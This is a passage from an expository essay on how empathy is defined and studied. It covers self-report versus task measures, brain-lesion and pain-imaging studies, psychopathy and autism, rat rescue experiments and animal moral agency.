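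The objection is also stronger against some versions of the restriction than others. Batson's definition of concern doesn't mention moral worth, so research can discover whether concern makes people help, or makes them unfair to children on a waiting list. Bollen's definition includes a standard of appropriateness. She accepts that numerical measures can't capture empathy in her sense, and suggests that researchers examine conversations for signs of humility and of the two errors. This might work for two people talking, but it would be hard to apply to rats. Anyone who wants to use the word for animals would do better to define it as a psychological state and argue separately that the state matters.

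### Whose morality?

Which kind of empathy counts as morally important seems to depend on one's moral theory. The Finnish review of Aaltola's book describes her as a sentimentalist, someone who thinks morality rests on feeling, so it isn't surprising that she puts affective empathy at the centre. Kennett is closer to Kant and thinks a person can be a moral agent without affective empathy. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they do, would presumably praise whichever kind leads to the most effective help. Bollen borrows the structure of virtue ethics, though she says she isn't committed to the theory. If researchers had to settle these disagreements before using the word, they might never be able to use it.

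They may not have to, because people with very different theories agree that it is good to care about others and bad to exploit them, and that is enough to exclude the swindler. Bollard, for example, finds a place for affective empathy within Kant's ethics. But she values it only as a means to doing one's duty, whereas Aaltola sees it as the basis of moral agency. They agree that it matters, but not on why or on how much would be missing without it.

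A nurse might feel nothing for her patients but carefully find out what they need and provide it, because she thinks it is her duty. Kennett could regard her as an admirable moral agent, while Aaltola would say that she lacks the foundation of moral agency. Some of her patients might be hurt to learn that she didn't care about them, but they could safely trust her with their lives. The argument for the moral restriction assumes that praise and trust go together, but people could agree that this nurse deserves trust and still disagree about whether to call her empathic.

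## Whether the parts of empathy come apart in people

The nurse who finds out what her patients need while feeling nothing for them is invented. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied whether real people can be like her and, more generally, whether someone can have one part of empathy without another.

### What each view predicts

If the kinds view is right, someone should be able to lose one of the states that people call empathy and keep another. Scores for these states should also correlate only weakly, because being good at one shouldn't make people much better at the rest. In de Waal's Russian doll version of the layered view, each outer layer depends on the ones inside it. Damage to the core should impair the outer layers, so if Ana could no longer catch or share anyone's feelings, she should also get worse at taking Ben's perspective. Damage to the outermost layer should leave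 the core working. Decety's version, in which empathy is an ability with several components, predicts less, because parts of one thing can fail separately, as a car's headlights can fail while its engine keeps running.

Correlations are a weaker test of these predictions than they seem. Reading aloud depends on eyesight, but among people who see well enough to read, those with the sharpest eyes aren't noticeably better at it. Similarly, perspective-taking could depend on contagion even if scores on the two were unrelated, as long as nearly everyone had enough contagion. A strong correlation wouldn't show that they are one ability either, just as left and right arms are separate limbs even though their lengths are closely correlated. Brain damage is a better test because it can remove an ability altogether.

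### Questionnaires and tasks

Psychologists often measure empathy by asking people about themselves. They also use tasks with right answers, such as choosing the word that describes the expression in a photograph. In *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019) combined 85 studies with 14,327 participants to see whether people who rate their own cognitive empathy highly do better on such tasks. They did only slightly better, with the ratings accounting for about 1% of the variance in performance.

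Variance measures how much scores differ from person to person. The share of it that one measure accounts for is the square of the correlation between the two measures, so 1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. An earlier meta-analysis by Hall and colleagues in 2009 found an average correlation of 0.12, or 1.4% of the variance. A correlation of 0.1 is weak. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 53 in 100 people who rate themselves above average will also perform above average, compared with 50 if the scores were unrelated.

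Murphy and Lilienfeld also found that people's ratings of their *affective* empathy predicted their performance on the cognitive tasks about as well as their ratings of their cognitive empathy did. So the cognitive empathy questionnaires weren't specifically related to the ability they were supposed to measure.

One explanation is that people are bad at judging their own abilities. Another, which *Measures of empathy and compassion* also mentions, is that questionnaires and tasks measure different things. Ana might often try to see things from Ben's point of view but usually get it wrong. She would score high on a questionnaire about her habits and low on a test of her accuracy, and both scores would be correct. Self-ratings of self-control, risk-taking and creativity also agree poorly with behaviour, so the 1% figure is not evidence of anything peculiar to empathy.

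Psychologists use the term "jingle error" for the assumption that two tests measure the same trait because they use the same name for it. The error is easy to make even when comparing only questionnaires. Murphy (2019) notes in *The Varieties of Self-Reported Empathic Tendencies* that questionnaires on emotional empathy differ widely in content, and that none of them measures more than one or two narrow aspects of it. If empathic people give more to charity in one study but not in another, the reason may be that the studies used different questionnaires.

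Some researchers have measured cognitive and affective empathy in the same people by both methods. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* compares a questionnaire with the Multifaceted Empathy Test, a task that uses photographs of people in emotional scenes. As *Cognitive flexibility as a protective factor for empathy* explains, the cognitive half of the task asks which of four words describes the person's state. The affective half asks how strongly the viewer feels what that person is feeling, on a scale from 1 to 9. The scores correlated as follows:

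| One score | The other score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, cognitive | Questionnaire, affective | 0.42 |
| Task, cognitive | Task, affective | −0.06 |
| Questionnaire, cognitive | Task, cognitive | −0.06 |
| Questionnaire, affective | Task, affective | 0.31 |
| Questionnaire, cognitive | Task, affective | 0.25 |

Cognitive and affective empathy are correlated on the questionnaire but unrelated on the task. Only one of the four scores, the cognitive half of the task, comes from questions with right answers. The affective half of the task is another self-rating. In the table, the self-ratings all correlate with each other, and neither of the correlations involving right answers differs reliably from zero. This could happen just because people who think of themselves as warm and perceptive rate themselves highly throughout. So we can't learn much from either the 0.42 or the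 −0.06 about how feeling and understanding are related.

Martingano and Konrath compared emotional and cognitive empathy less directly, by studying how each relates to rationality in two American samples and a meta-analysis of earlier work. People with more emotional empathy, including concern, distress and contagion, generally did worse on tests of rational thinking. Cognitive empathy was unrelated to performance on those tests, although people who had more of it described themselves as more rational. If the two were a single trait, they should have had the same relation to reasoning. This modestly supports the kinds view, though it still depends partly on what people say about themselves.

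### Brain damage

Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry (2009), in *Two systems for empathy*, tested two hypotheses close to the layered view and the kinds view. On the "dependence" hypothesis, cognitive empathy builds on emotional contagion, so anyone who loses emotional empathy must lose some cognitive empathy too. On the "exclusivity" hypothesis, either can fail without the other.

The study included 34 healthy people and 30 patients with damage to one area of the brain. Eleven patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Eight had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, an area on the lower side of the frontal lobe that some researchers think helps us imitate other people. The other eleven had damage outside the frontal lobes.

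Everyone filled in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire with four scales. The researchers averaged the scales for perspective-taking and imagining oneself into fiction to score cognitive empathy, and the scales for empathic concern and personal distress to score emotional empathy. Participants also looked at 52 photographs of people's eyes and chose which of two words described the emotion. Finally, they heard eight stories in which one person leaves the room and secretly peeks while another moves an object. Participants had to say what the mover thinks the one who left believes.

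The ventromedial patients did badly on the cognitive scales and the stories, but not on the emotional scales or the eyes test. The patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus showed the opposite pattern, making this a *double dissociation*. If researchers had found only the first pattern, the stories might have been harder than the eyes test, but difficulty can't explain both patterns. The findings also count against the dependence hypothesis, since some patients had apparently lost emotional empathy but could still take another's perspective.

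However, the tests don't clearly separate affective from cognitive empathy. Choosing the right word for a pair of eyes requires working out what someone feels, which is cognitive empathy, but Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues counted it as emotional empathy. On the personal distress scale, people report whether tense emotional situations scare them, and someone could say yes without ever sharing another person's feeling. The groups did not differ significantly on empathic concern. In the version that the journal *Brain* first published online, the average distress score for the inferior frontal group is slightly higher than for the healthy group (0.09 against −0.50), although according to the text the inferior frontal group had less emotional empathy. This may be a misprint, but it makes it hard to tell what those eight patients had lost.

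Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues are fairly cautious about their findings. Most of their patients had closed head injuries, which may have done more damage than the scans revealed. Both kinds of damage seemed to reduce both kinds of empathy slightly, though not significantly in so small a sample. The researchers also cite the point that a double dissociation shows only that two processes *can* be separate, not that they always are.

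Later work has not supported such a clear division between the two areas. Tsuchida and Fellows (2012), in *Are you upset?*, found that ventromedial damage made patients worse at detecting subtle facial expressions, an ability that the earlier study classed as emotional and found intact. *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing*, a review, even suggests that this region may be necessary for affective empathy but not for cognitive empathy. Part of its evidence is that ventromedial patients struggle to grasp the feeling behind an ironic remark. One could call this a failure of affective empathy, because they miss a feeling, or of cognitive empathy, because they fail to work it out, so researchers who disagree about what the region does may partly be disagreeing about labels.

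A September 2026 study separates being able to empathize from being willing to. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, tested 13 patients with this damage, 13 patients with other brain damage and 16 healthy people. Before each of 40 photographs of child refugees, participants chose whether to write about what the child was feeling or how the child looked. The ventromedial patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for the other patients and 37% for the healthy group, although the researchers had expected the ventromedial patients to avoid feelings. In a second task, participants chose whether to focus on another person's reaction to a picture or their own, and all three groups chose the other person about a third of the time.

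So these patients seem as willing as anyone to think about other people's feelings, at least in a laboratory. Scheffer and colleagues did not check whether the same patients were bad at it, as earlier ones were, and their groups were so small that they could have missed all but fairly large differences. They also describe an experiment in which people overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a bargaining game. Most people gave more money to a partner they thought was suffering, but ventromedial patients didn't. If this holds generally, a person could be willing to attend to suffering and still not respond to it with concern. But the patients in the game might also have misread how much their partner was suffering, which would explain why they didn't give more.

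### Felt and observed pain

Neuroscientists have also used pain to study how sharing works. In 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy for pain involves the affective but not the sensory components of pain. When you see a friend hurt her hand, your brain responds partly as it does when your own pain is unpleasant, but not as it does when you feel a pain located in your own hand. Many later studies also found that felt and observed pain activate some of the same areas, mainly the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex.

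Such overlap is weak evidence, because the two areas are active in many tasks, including some unrelated to pain. They might respond to anything that grabs our attention. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, used a better test. If we use our own pain system to empathize with someone in pain, then dulling our own pain should also dull our empathy. A placebo painkiller reduced people's pain, their empathy for other people's pain, and the brain activity that goes with that empathy. A drug that blocks the brain's own opioids, which produce the placebo's effect on pain, cancelled the effect on empathy as well.

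In a companion study, *Reduction of Empathy for Pain by Placebo Analgesia Suggests Functional Equivalence* (2015), the same team found no effect of the placebo on comparison measures unrelated to pain, which suggests that it didn't make people less responsive in general.

Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied painful heat at three temperatures to the arms and feet of 28 people and showed them pictures of injured hands and feet. They looked for patterns of whole-brain activity that predicted how intense people said each experience was. One pattern, taken from earlier research, distinguished the strongest heat from the weakest in every participant, but did no better than chance at distinguishing the worst injuries in the pictures from the mildest. A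 second pattern distinguished the injuries but did no better than chance with the heat.

Felt and observed pain again both activated the insula and cingulate cortex, but the detailed patterns of activity within those areas were different. The pattern for observed pain relied mostly on regions that are active when we think about other people's thoughts and intentions. This suggests that watching someone in pain is less like being in pain than the earlier studies implied.

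The instructions may explain part of the result, however. Krishnan and colleagues told participants to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies, which is self-oriented perspective-taking. They may therefore have found the pattern for deliberately imagining an injury, which could be quite different from the pattern for an involuntary wince at a friend's accident. In a smaller study of 15 people who only had to look at such pictures, the two patterns still separated felt from observed pain on average, but the one for observed pain was not reliable from person to person. The researchers also acknowledge that another method would have been more likely to find shared patterns.

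Both teams could be right. Felt and observed pain might both depend on something that the placebo affects, even if most of what happens in the brain is different, just as lowering the voltage in a house dims the lamps and slows the fans although they work differently. *Can the Neural Representation of Physical Pain Predict Empathy for Pain in Others?*, which applies Krishnan and colleagues' two patterns to three further sets of imaging data, still describes it as unresolved whether felt and observed pain share a basis.

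De Waal and Preston claim that all empathy draws on one's own representations of the other's state. People born unable to feel pain are a test of this claim. According to *Walking a fine line*, their insula and cingulate cortex respond when they see others in pain, as other people's do, so the response doesn't require having felt pain. De Waal and Preston could say that these people draw on other unpleasant experiences, such as fear or grief. This may be true, but it makes their claim much easier to satisfy, since everyone has had unpleasant experiences.

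Researchers may also have made feeling and understanding seem more separate than they are by studying them separately. Zaki (2011) observes that most brain-imaging studies examine either sharing another person's state or working it out, and that the two kinds of study use different methods. A researcher who shows people pictures of injuries in one experiment and asks them about false beliefs in another can expect different brain activity, whether or not feeling and understanding are separate. In an experiment on how accurately people judge each other's feelings, Zaki (2009) found that greater accuracy went with activity both in regions linked to sharing states and in regions linked to working them out. Zaki (2013) describes the field as moving from studying separate systems to studying how they interact.

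In a meta-analysis of imaging studies, Schurz and colleagues (2021) found a hierarchy, with some tasks relying mainly on cognitive processes, some mainly on affective ones, and others on both. This hierarchy groups tasks by the processes they rely on, but it doesn't show that one kind of process depends on the other. To support de Waal's Russian doll model, researchers would have to show that the cognitive processes fail without the affective ones.

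### Psychopathic and autistic people

Textbooks often treat psychopathy and autism as opposites. Like Bollard, *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population* attributes an affective deficit to psychopathy and a cognitive one to autism. If this were right, it would be another double dissociation that did not depend on a few patients with head injuries.

Some evidence on psychopathy fits the view that the parts of empathy can vary separately. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* found that people with less affective empathy had more psychopathic traits, whichever measure of empathy the researchers used, while skill at recognizing emotions in faces was unrelated to those traits. But the researchers warn that the empathy and psychopathy questionnaires may contain overlapping items. The standard checklist that clinicians use to diagnose psychopathy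 has a similar problem. It includes "lack of empathy", so people who score high on it are likely to lack empathy in some sense. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* quotes researchers who worry that courts and prisons will treat offenders more harshly because a diagnosis of psychopathy leads people to assume they have no empathy.

It is also unclear whether psychopathic people can't share feelings or just don't. In 2013, Meffert and colleagues found that the brain responses of psychopathic offenders differed less from other people's when both groups were told to empathize. Scheffer and colleagues think this and similar work suggests that psychopathic people may be able to empathize but are not inclined to do so spontaneously. On this reading, they are almost the opposite of the ventromedial patients, who seem willing to empathize but less able to.

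This complicates Bollard's reply to Kennett, which assumes that psychopaths lack affective empathy. A man who can share his victim's fear when a researcher asks him to, but doesn't while robbing her, seems to have the capacity for affective empathy but lack the concern that would lead him to use it. Still, his brain activity when he is asked to empathize might come from imagining the injury to himself, in which case it wouldn't show that he minded what happened to her.

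The evidence on autism faces more basic objections. In 2008, Dziobek and colleagues reported that adults with Asperger syndrome scored lower than controls on cognitive empathy but not on emotional empathy in the Multifaceted Empathy Test, which agrees with the usual contrast. But that test measures cognitive empathy by asking people to infer feelings from photographs, and emotional empathy by asking them to rate their own feelings. A person who has trouble with photographs of faces might still understand a friend well from what she says.

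Bollen argues that measures of empathy generally favour the way non-autistic people express themselves. Test designers often assume that a certain face or posture goes with a certain feeling, and count only one sort of reply as appropriate. Someone who shows sympathy differently will score badly however sympathetic she is. The people in the tests' photographs and film clips usually have typical expressions too, so the tests don't measure whether anyone can understand an autistic person. Bollen quotes autistic people who describe strong responses to other people's emotions, including one who feels them "so much it bleeds into you".

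Besides criticizing the Empathy Quotient's validation as circular, Bollen cites a review by Harrison and colleagues that found problems with all the best-known questionnaires on empathy as a trait. The review found too little evidence that they measure what they claim to measure, or that they have *measurement invariance*, which means measuring the same thing in different groups. Many of the items are vague or non-literal, and autistic and non-autistic people may interpret them differently. If an item asks whether someone can put himself in another person's shoes, for example, a low score might reflect how he read the question. Researchers can't compare two groups' empathy by their scores until they know that the scores mean the same thing in both.

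If the questionnaires aren't valid across groups, they also can't show that autistic people have normal or unusually strong affective empathy. First-hand descriptions are better evidence that some autistic people share others' feelings intensely, but they don't show how common this is. So the contrast between psychopathy and autism is a reasonable hypothesis, but it supports the kinds view much less than people often suppose.

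### Separable parts and separate names

The evidence counts most strongly against the strict version of the Russian doll model, in which nobody can take another's perspective without first catching or sharing a feeling. Some people with little affective empathy apparently still understand others well. But nearly all the relevant patients suffered their injuries as adults, after decades of catching other people's moods. So sharing feelings might still be necessary for learning to understand people, even if adults can manage without it. To rule this out, researchers would need to find people who had never shared a feeling and still became good at understanding others.

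Decety and Zaki hold looser versions of the layered view. They expect the components to be distinguishable and to work together in ordinary life, and the imaging results are consistent with both expectations. This is partly because their versions predict so little that it would be hard to describe a patient who could refute them.

The kinds view is probably right that sharing feelings and working them out can occur separately. But Batson distinguished eight phenomena, and most of this research compares only two groups of them, divided differently from study to study. It provides especially little evidence about empathic concern, which matters most to many defenders of the moral restriction. In the best-known lesion study, the groups did not differ significantly on concern. The researchers also averaged concern with personal distress, although Batson's experiments suggest that the two lead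 people to behave quite differently.

These dissociations don't settle what to call empathy. Coplan, who reserves the word for a single process, and Reiljan, who uses it for several, could both accept every dissociation described here. Brain damage can take away someone's ability to see colour but leave her able to see movement, and in other patients it does the reverse. Both abilities still count as vision because we see colour and movement with our eyes. A scan or a lesion might show that two parts of empathy work separately, but a defender of the broad use would still have to say what they have in common that makes them both empathy.

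## Empathy in animals

Rats can't say how they feel, so researchers have to infer their feelings from their behaviour and from changes in their bodies. In the best-known experiment of this kind, rats freed other rats from a tube. Researchers disagree about why the rats did this and about which reasons would make it empathy.

### The trapped rat

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena where its cagemate of two weeks was shut in a narrow tube. The free rat had no training in opening the tube, but could release the other by pushing hard enough to tip the door over. If it failed, the experimenters eventually opened the door halfway so that the trapped rat wouldn't learn to give up. They repeated this on 12 days.

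The free rats took about a week to learn to open the door. By the end, 23 of the 30 were opening it within minutes, compared with only 5 of 40 rats when the tube was empty or contained a toy rat. At first the rats froze when the door fell, but later they lifted it with their heads and didn't freeze, which suggests that they expected it to open.

In another version, the arena contained a second tube with five chocolate chips. After a few days of practice, the free rats opened the two tubes about equally quickly. They could have eaten all the chocolate, but on average they ate 3.5 chips and left 1.5 for their cagemates. When the other tube was empty, they went for the chocolate first and ate nearly all of it.

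Bartal and her colleagues showed that freeing a cagemate was worth about as much to a rat as chocolate. They had not kept their rats short of food, and they found no difference in how soon the rats opened the tube holding the cagemate and the tube holding chocolate. Retellings tend to exaggerate this result. *Animal empathy reconsidered* describes a hungry rat that frees its companion before going for the chocolate, and asks why a rat that only wanted company would do things in that order.

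"Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats" concluded that free rats released their trapped cagemates to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". So the rats may have felt personal distress or empathic concern, which are very different motives. In the University of Chicago Magazine, Bartal said the free rat is "catching the distress", and Mason described its reward for helping as "Yahoo for me!" These descriptions sound more like contagion followed by relief than like concern. Batson separated the two motives in people by giving some of them an easy way to leave. A similar test for rats would be to give the free rat somewhere more comfortable to go and see whether it still opened the door.

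Other scientists also described the result in their own terms. In UChicago News' *Helping your fellow rat*, Jeffrey Mogil, who has studied how mice pick up each other's pain, calls it "more than empathy" because the rats helped. If empathy means concern, though, picking up another rat's distress and then ending it would be less than empathy. In National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, de Waal traces the rats' behaviour to old brain circuits that mammals share. He could call the rats empathic whichever motive they had.

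### Distress or company?

Bartal and her colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the free rats only wanted company. They let the trapped rat escape only into a separate arena, where the free rat couldn't reach it. Nine rats that had already learned to open the door kept opening it for their cagemates over several weeks, but stopped when the tube was empty.

In 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues used the same arrangement with rats that had not first learned to open the door in the ordinary way, and those rats never learned to open it. The rats they released often went back into the tube. Free rats with experience of the door kept touching it even when this no longer released another rat. Silberberg proposes that a trapped rat leaves at first because the tube is new and frightening, and that as it gets used to the tube, both rats mostly want to be near each other.

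Researchers have since tried to distinguish between the two explanations. In an experiment by Sato and colleagues, rats opened a door for a companion in a pool of water, but not when the pool was dry. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* describes this as strong evidence against the desire for company as the explanation, because company was available either way. But Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues gave rats the same choice in a maze and then ran five more experiments. They found that rats preferred to release the wet rat partly for its company and partly because they liked being near the pool.

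*Anxiolytic Treatment* also reports that rats given an anti-anxiety drug opened a tube to get chocolate but not to free a cagemate. If rats free cagemates for company, as Silberberg suggests, the drugged rats should have done both, unless the drug also made company less attractive. The result doesn't show that undrugged rats were concerned for their cagemates, however. They may have been helping to reduce their own anxiety, which would explain why the drug stopped them.

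All of this assumes that being shut in the tube is distressing. Bartal and her colleagues recorded alarm calls in 13% of their sound samples when a rat was in the tube, compared with 3 to 5% when none was, and concluded that the trapped rats were stressed. A later replication, *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, challenges that conclusion. If the trapped rat is not distressed, the free rat cannot be catching its distress. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint* suggests that mice may be attracted to the tube itself.

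Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, first trained rats to open a door and then found that they opened it more often and sooner for a trapped cagemate than for an empty tube. So the other rat matters to them, but a rat that wanted company would behave the same way. *Animal empathy reconsidered* cites one study in which rats stopped helping when they couldn't meet the rat they had freed, and another in which they helped anyway. The desire for company probably explains much of the behaviour, but it is unclear how much it leaves unexplained.

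### Rats and ants

Vasconcelos, Hollis and colleagues (2012), in *Pro-sociality without empathy*, point out that ants rescue each other too. In experiments described in *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*, ants that found a nestmate tied down with nylon thread and partly buried in sand dug the sand away and bit at the thread. A review of ant rescue, *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, finds this strikingly similar to how Bartal's free rats dug at and bit the tube. Yet the rat researchers called the rats' behavior evidence of empathy, while the ant researchers explained the rescues without mentioning shared feelings.

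The comparison shows that rescue alone isn't evidence of empathy. Rats may still rescue for a different reason than ants do, since a rat's brain is much more like ours. Vasconcelos and colleagues think researchers must establish that the helper represents the other's emotional state and aims to improve its wellbeing.

Some researchers recommend two tests from research on learning. The first is goal devaluation. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar, and an experimenter then makes sugar disgusting to it. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing to get sugar. If it continues, it was probably acting from habit. In experiments where a rat can open a door to free its cagemate from a tube, researchers might let the free rat discover that its cagemate no longer minds the tube. A rat that cared only about its cagemate's welfare should then lose interest in the door. The second test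 is whether an animal notices that its action no longer has its usual effect. Silberberg's rats did poorly by this standard, because they kept touching a door that freed nobody.

In 2012 Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that empathy was unproven outside humans. But they define empathy as the capacity to recognize and share another's feelings, which doesn't require wanting to help. The swindler who shares Ben's dismay would have empathy by their definition, yet he could never pass their tests. The tests measure concern well, but an animal that failed them might still share feelings.

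### Evidence for a shared feeling

It is also hard to show that animals share feelings. Adriaense, Koski and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the comparative study of empathy and related phenomena in animals*, argue that researchers have often claimed emotional contagion too easily. If contagion means that one animal's emotion comes to match another's, an experiment has to show that the first animal has an emotion, that the second has a matching one, and that the second got it from the first.

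Copying another animal's behavior isn't enough to show emotional contagion. Some researchers have treated contagious yawning as a sign of contagion or even of empathy, but it isn't clear what emotion a yawn would pass on. Children catch emotions from birth but don't start catching yawns until they are four or five. Young ravens that see another raven play may start to play too, but it's similarly unclear what emotion they would be catching, because animals also play when they are tense, as chimpanzees do before feeding.

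Agitation alone isn't enough to establish empathy in an animal. Adriaense and colleagues distinguish arousal, or how worked up an animal is, from valence, or whether its state is pleasant or unpleasant. A racing heart might mean fear, excitement or close attention. *Observation of rescue behaviour in wild boar (Sus scrofa)* cites a sow's raised hair as evidence that she may have felt empathy when she freed two young boars from a trap. Raised hair suggests that she was aroused, but it doesn't show that she felt what the young boars felt.

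The animal might also be reacting to the situation rather than to the other animal's emotion. Chimpanzees' skin temperature fell when they watched another chimpanzee get an injection, but it also fell when they saw only the needle, probably because they remembered their own visits from the vet. Adriaense and colleagues therefore recommend that the second animal not see what causes the first one's emotion. They also recommend measuring behaviour, bodily changes and judgment together. In one study that came close to this, hens could not see what was distressing their chicks, but their hearts still beat faster, their eyes got cooler, and they preened less and called more. But the researchers admitted that the hens might only have been paying closer attention.

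Adriaense and colleagues tried to measure valence in ravens by drawing on the tendency of people in a bad mood to expect bad outcomes. They first taught ravens that a cue on one side meant a good reward and a cue on the other side did not. The experimenters then offered each raven's partner a good food and a poor one, and took one away. The raven could see how its partner behaved but couldn't tell which food was gone. Afterwards it faced a cue in the middle, which could have meant either outcome. Ravens that had watched a disappointed partner were slower to approach the cue, as if they expected less.

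The raven experiment provides some of the better evidence of contagion in an animal, but it doesn't show that the raven knew its gloom had come from its partner. Researchers have used mirrors to test whether animals distinguish themselves from others, and great apes can recognize themselves. But recognizing its own body doesn't show that an animal can tell its own feelings from another's, which Adriaense and colleagues regard as even harder to test.

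### Comforting

In rescue experiments, the helper might only want to reach the other animal or the tube. Such motives are less likely to explain comforting. Prairie voles groom a mate that has been through stress, and chimpanzees embrace or touch the loser of a fight. *Animal empathy reconsidered* rates the evidence for such consolation as convincing in apes and suggestive in rodents.

A vole that sees its mate distressed shows a matching rise in a stress hormone and becomes more anxious. Adriaense and colleagues approve of combining these measures, though the hormone alone would show only arousal. They note that researchers on consolation often don't test for emotional contagion. A chimpanzee could put an arm around the loser of a fight without sharing his misery. *Tactful animals*, by Monsó and Wrage, argues that scientists have worked with too narrow an idea of moral behaviour and should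 pay more attention to how animals touch each other.

In February 2025, two teams reported in the journal *Science* that mice tend companions that researchers have anaesthetized. The mice sniffed and groomed them, then bit at their mouths and pulled on their tongues, which helped to open their airways. The unconscious mice woke sooner, and mice did more for companions they knew. The behaviour looks like first aid, but an unconscious mouse presumably feels nothing, so the helper can't be catching or sharing its distress. If empathy requires affective matching, this isn't empathy. Hoffman's definition could still include it if the helper was alarmed, because alarm suits the unconscious mouse's situation better than the helper's own. Alternatively, the helper might be reacting to a body that doesn't respond as usual, without any idea that something is wrong.

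### One experiment, several answers

Someone who asks whether Bartal's rats had empathy will get different answers from people who accept exactly the same results:

| What "empathy" means | What the free rat would need | Do the results show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any matching state that comes from attending to another (de Waal) | To catch the trapped rat's distress | Perhaps, if the trapped rat was distressed |
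| A flexible response to another's feelings, in the wide sense of *Animal empathy reconsidered* | To register the distress and respond to it | To some extent |
| A shared feeling whose source one knows (de Vignemont and Singer) | Also to know that its distress came from the other rat | No |
| Empathic concern | To want the other rat to be better off | No, since it may have wanted relief or company |
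| Imagining another's position and sharing the feeling, while keeping self and other apart (Coplan) | To imagine what being in the tube was like for the other rat | No |

In the last three rows, "no" means that the experiment doesn't show that rats can do it, though they might be able to. More experiments could change any of these answers, but they couldn't settle which row is the right one.

*Animal empathy reconsidered* gives each species a profile instead of a yes or no. It scores abilities as 0, 2 or 4 and averages the scores within five dimensions. Rodents average 0.4 out of 4 on cognitive perspective-taking. The average is 2.8 for great apes, for dogs and wolves, and for ravens and their relatives. This is more informative than saying that apes have empathy and rats don't. But the wide definition still determines what goes into the profile, including tool use, which many people would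 not consider part of empathy.

Researchers can also avoid the word "empathy". *Exploring rodent prosociality* uses "prosocial" for rodent behaviour that benefits others, because "empathy" implies that rodents understand and feel another's suffering. This is sensible when the question is what rodents do, but people who want to know whether a rat minds when its cagemate suffers will still need words for what the rat feels.

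### Being moral without reading minds

In *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers*, the philosopher Susana Monsó argues that an animal can act morally without understanding that others have minds, though many philosophers have thought it can't. She considers animals that notice how others behave but have no idea of mental states. Such an animal can hear a squeal and see a limp, but can't think "she is in pain".

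Monsó describes minimal moral empathy, in which one of these animals sees another behaving in a distressed way and becomes distressed by contagion. Its distress is about the other's behaviour, and reliably moves it to approach and comfort the other. Ana's low spirits, by contrast, aren't about Ben when she blames them on a bad night's sleep. In *Morality Without Mindreading*, Monsó argues that the animal's distress has moral content, because the animal responds to the other's distress as something bad, although it can't form a thought about the other's mind. She accepts that moral judgment may well require some understanding of minds, and claims only that moral behaviour doesn't.

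Monsó's animal comforts another that is squealing. If it simply found squealing unpleasant and wanted it to stop, it should be just as content to move away. Her argument shows that such an animal is possible, but scientists still need to find out whether any exist. They would have to show that an animal's distress is directed at the other animal, which is harder than showing that its mood has changed.

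Monsó builds on the work of Mark Rowlands, who separates moral subjects from moral agents. On his view, a dog that comforts a crying child out of concern may be a moral subject. But the dog isn't a moral agent, because it can't examine its motives and ask whether they are good. Critics reply that a creature that can't examine its motives is merely controlled by them. Rowlands answers that being able to examine them doesn't obviously solve this problem. If motives can control a person, so can the person's thoughts about those motives, and we would then need to explain how the person controls those thoughts.

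Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, thinks moral agency comes in degrees and doesn't have to include responsibility. She can therefore count as moral agents some animals that Rowlands would call only moral subjects. Much of this difference is again about words, since both can say that an animal acts well without being responsible for it.

Experiments suggest that great apes lack norms of cooperation and fairness, and don't punish those who wrong others. In *Empathy in Other Apes*, Andrews and Gruen (2014) discuss the worry that if apes have empathy but don't use it to help or punish, it's unclear what it is for. They think the answer lies in getting clearer about what empathy is and how it functions. The worry seems to expect too much of empathy. A mother can comfort a child who has been pushed over without wanting to punish whoever pushed him, and if Prinz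 is right, punishing has more to do with anger than with empathy.

These philosophers would probably react differently to a narrow use of the word. Rowlands could accept almost any narrow definition, since his argument depends only on animals having emotions such as concern, whatever we call them. Monsó's minimal moral empathy is already narrow, because it excludes plain contagion. She could accept the moral restriction if it covered the emotion she describes, but not if it also required an understanding of minds. Andrews and Gruen have more reason to resist, because they want to explain how apes can be empathetic despite lacking some human norms. They could accept a definition that distinguished empathy from helping and punishing, but Coplan's might exclude the apes they write about.

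### Does it matter if Coplan excludes animals?

Coplan's definition excludes most animals because, as far as anyone has shown, they don't imagine another's situation from the other's point of view. Even the apes' average of 2.8 comes mostly from tests of whether they know what others can see, want or are attending to. None of this shows that an ape imagines what losing a fight is like for the loser. An ape that did, and that met Coplan's other conditions, would count as empathetic under her definition.

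Coplan is proposing a narrow use of "empathy", not describing how people already use it, so she can admit that some of the many people who say their dogs have empathy will have to use a different word. Similarly, a definition of "reading" isn't wrong just because it excludes bees, even though bees get information from each other's dances.

A definition that almost no animal meets leaves researchers who study how empathy evolved with very little to compare. Adriaense and colleagues similarly object to judging animals by human definitions. They propose studying contagion, consolation and helping separately, and no longer offering each of them as evidence of empathy. Coplan could agree to that, and their paper cites her when it criticizes the Russian doll model for blurring these phenomena.

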